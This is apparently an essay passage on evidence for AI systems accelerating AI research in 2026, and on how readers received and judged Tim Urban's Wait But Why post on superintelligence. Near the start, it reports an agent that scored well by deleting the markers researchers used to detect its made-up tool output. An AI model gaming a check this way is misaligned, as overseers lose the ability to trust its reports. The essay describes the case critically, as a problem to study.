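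These are large gains, and people did not write the changes. But the language model inside the agent stayed the same. The system improved only the code around the model, and the original model limits how far that can go. The researchers also set the tests and the rule for choosing parents, which the system could not change. Better coding agents are better at editing their own code, so the experiment shows a self-improvement loop below human level. However, 80 rounds are too few to tell whether the gains would have continued or levelled off as EURISKO's did.

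In a separate run, the researchers rewarded agents for no longer making up the output of tools they hadn't used. One agent got a top score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect made-up output. Huxiu's essay *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* ("AI has begun to 'improve itself', are we really finished...?", 2026) treats this kind of cheating as a general obstacle. A computer can check a proof or the result of a game, but no ready-made test exists for a scientific breakthrough or a better network design. An AI that grades itself with a substitute test may learn to score well on it while its real ability gets worse.

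### Google DeepMind's two accounts

By late 2026, AI was doing much of the programming at the leading laboratories. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the share of code changes at Google DeepMind written largely by AI rose from about 44 per cent in April to 91 per cent in September.

Yet about 88 per cent of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. The two figures are compatible because AI can write nearly every line of a change while an engineer corrects its approach several times. Huxiu explains that the company counted a change as autonomous if people gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. So some of the remaining 12 per cent also had human help.

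Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" (research and development). It also found that AI is taking over some parts of the work but people remain involved.

Programmers can work much faster without making research as a whole much faster. Huxiu points to Amdahl's law, which says that the steps nobody can speed up limit the speed of the whole. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. Training a large model still takes months, and new data centres take years to build.

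In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The company had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), AI now helps design networks, tune settings, generate training data and debug its successors. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

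This statement and the October report could both be true, although the statement sounds like a reversal. New ideas in AI get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so AI's help might be a major reason progress has kept its pace, even if it hasn't sped progress up. The statement is still weaker evidence than the report because it comes from an executive talking about his own company's products and gives no measurement of how much AI contributed.

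### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, came to a different conclusion about Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Its investigators interviewed staff and got access to internal data, including training measurements and the scores of unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's AI had been improving at roughly twice its earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

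In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates in three steps how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to produce that result. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

AI gets better partly because companies use more computing power to train it and partly because researchers find better methods. Suppose each normally contributes half of the progress. For total progress to double while computing power grows at its usual rate, methods have to improve three times as fast as usual. Cotra's range for this step is two to three times.

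Finding better methods requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays fixed, the rate of discovery in a standard economic model grows with the square root of labour. Tripling the rate then requires nine times as much labour, and Cotra's range becomes four to nine times as much.

Finally, faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so it takes more and more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra therefore puts the present increase at perhaps ten times, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve times. The agreement doesn't confirm much, because the calculation rests on rough assumptions and people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up.

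Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. The redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks and the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz, who accepts the conclusions, concedes that the public models alone would support a different account, with one sudden jump and otherwise no change in pace.

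Even so, METR had better access than any other outside group has described, and its finding surprised some of its own staff. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped Cotra with the modelling, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The result is good evidence that AI now substantially accelerates research at one leading laboratory. It doesn't contradict Google DeepMind's report, which concerns a different company with its own models and measurement method.

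Tests of publicly available models also suggest that AI research still needs people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes that it cannot, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval. Owen's answer is consistent with METR's finding at Anthropic, because AI can make researchers much faster long before it can replace them.

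### The last stretch to human level

Whether Urban or Muehlhauser was right depends on how far AI now is from human level. Kavukcuoglu calls human-level AI a long-term goal, and its exact definition is unsettled. If it means doing most intellectual tasks about as well as an ordinary person, the leading models are close to it or already there, and they got there largely through human engineering. If it means matching experts at practically everything, some work remains, and AI may do a large part of it.

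Some forecasters expect AI to do that work very soon. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, extending the trend gives superintelligence within a year. Most outside researchers had projected much later dates, as had *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress.

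Both forecasts start from data about one company, so they add little independent support for METR's finding. Mowshowitz finds such dates believable but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that research could still hit a bottleneck.

If AI takes over AI research first and matches people at everything else afterwards, it will reach human level by improving itself, as Urban expected. But people will have directed the work until near the end, which fits Muehlhauser's "relatively shortly before" just as well. Urban's view would fit better than Muehlhauser's only if AI took over research while it was still far from human level in most other ways. Chalmers doubted whether one ability would bring others with it. If it doesn't, a machine that excels at programming might improve AI research for years before it could do everything a person can.

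People may also keep directing the work after they no longer need to. Kavukcuoglu has said Google will maintain human oversight. Huxiu reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a breakthrough model to develop the next one. Chalmers had expected that if anything stopped an intelligence explosion, it would most likely be such a decision, by people or by the machines themselves.

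## Who read the post and what they took from it

By the time Urban published the second part of the post, people had shared the first about 22,000 times on social media. One early reader predicted it would be the "go-to popular introduction" to AI risk for the next few years. In May 2015 Muehlhauser judged the two parts to be probably among the most-read introductions to superintelligence since Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, published about a decade earlier.

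Y Combinator (2018), a company that funds startups, later introduced Urban on its podcast as the writer of posts on AI, Elon Musk and the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why nobody has found signs of aliens) that people had read millions of times. That total covers several posts, but the early shares make hundreds of thousands of readers plausible for the AI post alone. Many of them may not have finished it. The two parts total 23,532 words, or about an hour and a half of reading, according to Product Hunt's *ai revolution*, in which a reader offers a shortened version.

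### Recommendations and recruits

People who work on AI risk soon began recommending Urban's series to newcomers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, recommended it in June 2015. Guan (2015), in *Wait But Why*, called the series "a perfect primer for the layperson" and thought it thorough enough for people who already knew something about the subject. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, later recorded an audio version for its students.

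The blog's fans also include Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the University of Pennsylvania's business school. Liking the blog doesn't mean they endorse the AI post, let alone its account of how to build human-level AI.

Two surveys give some idea of how many people the post drew into the field. Both concern effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into AI risk. In late 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds such work, asked people how they had first come across the movement or related ideas, such as Bostrom's writing on human extinction. Wait But Why got half as many mentions as Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge part of their income to charity. The foundation's analyst found the blog "surprisingly effective". However, some of the people who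 mentioned it had come through Urban's post on choosing a career.

The sample was also unusual because Open Philanthropy invited 242 people whose careers its advisers considered especially valuable, of whom 217 replied. Such a sample can include people whose lives the post changed, but it leaves out readers who carried on as before. Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022* was open to the whole movement and drew more than 3,500 responses. Only 34 people mentioned a blog as where they first heard of effective altruism, and Wait But Why was among the three blogs they named most.

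Urban told Y Combinator that after he gave a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, two students told him his posts had decided their careers. One was going to work at SpaceX and the other in AI. He counted this as 120 years of human effort and thought it was about as big an effect as he could have.

### What people passed on

The people who recommended the post mostly focused on what happens after AI reaches human level. In February 2015 Kottke, who runs a well-known blog of links, quoted Urban's story of a machine that starts at the level of a four-year-old and produces a grand theory of physics within an hour, along with his remark that there is no word for an IQ of 12,952. A recommendation of *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* on the blog Mike Industries described the likely outcomes as "extinction or immortality" and included an excerpt about a staircase of intelligence,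 on which a machine just two steps above people would be as far beyond them as they are beyond chimpanzees.

Other recommendations focus on the opening. *Must-read piece by Tim Urban (WaitButWhy)* (2015), on a futurist's website, highlights the drawings of exponential progress, and *The Path to Superintelligent AI* (2025) begins its summary with the three levels of AI. BlueDot says *The AI Revolution* uses historical analogies to show that progress may speed up, and explains how AI could improve itself from human level to superintelligence. BlueDot's description doesn't mention the three routes to human-level AI, although the full recording covers them.

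The three routes come between a striking graph and a passage about a machine that outgrows humanity in an afternoon. Someone with room for one paragraph will understandably quote the passage about the machine.

A few readers noticed the routes and didn't like them. In the discussion under Boing Boing's *“The Road to Superintelligence,” meaty long-read on future of artificial intelligence*, one reader gave up at Urban's praise of genetic algorithms, calling them one of the less efficient ways to search. The same reader asked why Urban had left out Cyc, Douglas Lenat's decades-long attempt to give a computer common sense by entering facts and rules by hand. It was a good question, since Cyc was the best-known example of direct programming, a method missing from Urban's list. Another reader thought Urban had made the usual layman's mistake of assuming that AI means a computerized copy of a human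 mind, which has little to do with what most AI researchers work on.

There is clear evidence that readers took the intelligence explosion and the staircase from the post, but almost none that they took the three routes as a set. An explainer that listed copying the brain, evolution and self-improvement would not prove that Urban's list had spread, because its writer could have found all three in Bostrom. Only a citation of the post, or a reuse of its joke about the pupil copying a neighbour's answers, would show that the list came from Urban.

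### Whether readers changed their minds

Many readers said the post changed how they saw the future. The reader on Product Hunt said it had turned that view inside out. Another had thought superintelligence unlikely but finished the post thinking it quite likely, and added that even the happy outcomes sounded like an awful way to organise society. People who are unmoved by a post rarely write about it, so these testimonials can't show how common such changes of mind were.

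Better evidence comes from the *AI Persuasion Experiment* (September 2016), which the psychiatrist Scott Alexander ran on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He was writing a persuasive essay on AI risk and wanted to know whether an existing one was already better. The last digit of each participant's birth date decided which of five essays they read. Four argued that AI was dangerous: Urban's first part, a draft by Alexander, and essays by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The fifth, by the physicist Sean Carroll, was about whether we live in a simulation and served as a placebo.

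More than three thousand people took part in Alexander's experiment. He removed the authors' names, and two-thirds of readers did not know who had written the essay they read. According to Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, average concern about AI risk rose by half a point on a ten-point scale. The four essays on AI did significantly better than the placebo but did not differ significantly from one another. Alexander (2016), in *AI Persuasion Followup Survey*, surveyed the same people again a month later and found that about two-thirds of the effect remained.

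Half the participants had also rated their concern before reading. One of the blog's readers used the published data to work out how many people's level of concern each essay had changed.

| Essay | Less concerned | No change | More concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 7.2% | 29.3% | 63.5% |
| Alexander | 4.5% | 32.1% | 63.4% |
| Cantor | 4.5% | 33.6% | 61.9% |
| Cohen | 4.3% | 31.4% | 64.3% |
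| Placebo | 5.5% | 44.1% | 50.4% |

In the first row, nearly two-thirds of Urban's readers became more concerned about AI, but so did half the people who read about simulations, perhaps because answering questions about a danger makes it seem more serious. The difference, about 13 percentage points, is a fairer estimate of how many readers Urban persuaded. Some of that may be politeness, as one commenter suggested, since these were Alexander's own readers and most could tell what he hoped to find. Urban also put off the largest share of readers, but with roughly 360 people per essay, the gap is about ten readers and could easily be chance.

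Alexander asked readers how likely people were to invent human-level AI before 2100, but he didn't ask about the three routes, which are meant to help answer that question. The average answer rose only from 5.7 to 5.9. It moved twice as far on whether a superintelligence would turn hostile. These averages combine all four essays, and Alexander found little evidence that any one of them did better than the others on a particular question.

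Cantor wrote his essay because he was "not entirely satisfied" with Urban's treatment. By his own estimate, it was about a fifth as long as the others, but it worried nearly as many people, so Urban's readers probably didn't need his account of how engineers might build human-level AI to start worrying about it. The effect of Cantor's essay seemed to fade faster over the month, which Alexander attributed to noise.

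These results tell us little about the general public, because only about 2 per cent of participants had never heard of the debate over AI risk and 60 per cent knew it fairly well. The 38 per cent who knew a little became 0.8 points more concerned, which was not clearly different from the change among everyone else. Alexander warned that he might be reading too much into noise, but concluded that people who wanted to persuade a friend might as well send them Urban's post.

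### How well it informed them

Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, commented under Muehlhauser's reply that the post came much closer to getting the subject right than almost anything else he had seen for the same audience. He hoped Urban would revise it to include the corrections. Another commenter thought the post was better than almost anything else most of its readers would find online. Muehlhauser agreed with the post in general and thanked Urban for writing it.

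This defence has some merit. A beginner in 2015 had probably got their ideas about AI from films, and Urban told them firmly that the danger was not a machine that turns evil. One reader in the Slate Star Codex discussion first heard of AI risk from Urban and went looking for more serious texts, despite seeing at once that his graphs were poor and some of his claims overblown.

Other readers were more critical of the graphs. One graph shows human progress rising steeply over time, with no units on either axis, and a reader on the same page complained that it relied on the authority of science without containing any data. Someone on Boing Boing proposed measuring progress in "kiloadvances". A milder critic at Slate Star Codex thought most of the argument still held once the statistics were fixed, but would hesitate to send the post to anyone pedantic and good at maths.

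The more serious complaint is that Urban presented the views of a few futurists as those of experts in general. He wrote that many thinkers in the field expected a very quick jump from human level to superintelligence, but Muehlhauser pointed out that this was a minority position. Urban said Kurzweil's predictions had a pretty good record and linked to an article that put it at 86 per cent, a figure Kurzweil got by grading his own predictions. Independent graders scored him much lower, though Muehlhauser still guessed that his record was fairly impressive. Urban was also struck that Kurzweil's critics accepted the wonders Kurzweil promised and disputed only whether people would survive to enjoy them. But the critic he had in mind was Bostrom, another futurist, and Muehlhauser thought most AI scientists would have said that such things obviously couldn't happen.

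Urban's research method may help to explain this. He told Y Combinator that he tries to go from about two or three to five or six on a scale where a doctorate gets someone to seven or eight. For a heavily researched post, he starts by opening 70 or 80 links from web searches, mostly to secondary sources, and pastes each opinion he finds next to its opposite. This is a sensible way to learn what people writing about a subject disagree on, but it is less good at finding researchers who think the subject is too remote to write about, as much of the AI profession did in 2015.

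Urban's dates were less misleading than his critics sometimes implied. His median of 2040 for human-level AI came from several groups that included many people who were not AI scientists, while the most-cited researchers gave 2050. Muehlhauser preferred the later figure but conceded that the difference wasn't big. A commenter on *New, Brief Popular-Level Introduction to AI Risks and Superintelligence*, a LessWrong post recommending Urban's piece, objected that Urban's wording made 2040 sound more certain than it was. Experts thought human-level AI was only as likely as not by that year, and they were 90 per cent confident of it only by 2075. Urban changed the line soon afterwards.

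Several of the worst errors were in the passages on the three routes, including the claims that a flatworm had been emulated and that most plans for human-level AI relied on self-improvement. People shared those passages least, so the errors probably did less harm than a similar mistake about the intelligence explosion would have, but they did some. In June 2020 a visitor to Muehlhauser's page asked why he denied that anyone had emulated the flatworm, saying "the video seemed convincing".

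### What Urban kept

When Urban later spoke about AI in public, he left out much the same material as the people who had recommended him. In the talk that Knowledge at Wharton describes, he imagined bringing George Washington to the present in a time machine, explained the three levels of AI, compared people to chimpanzees, and described a machine climbing an evolutionary step every hour. He still gave 2040 and 2060 as the median dates. The magazine's account doesn't mention copying the brain or rerunning evolution. It reports him saying, about how computers might acquire general intelligence, that machine learning was headed that way.

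Urban gave machine learning even more attention when he chaired a panel for the World Science Festival's *Teach Your Robots Well*. Introducing Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, he described the move from hand-written rules to machine learning as one of the field's major shifts and credited LeCun with helping to make it possible. LeCun said the networks behind it were inspired by the brain "a little bit". He thought they still lacked a baby's ability to learn how the world works by watching it, and he didn't expect truly intelligent machines until somebody worked out how to give them that ability.
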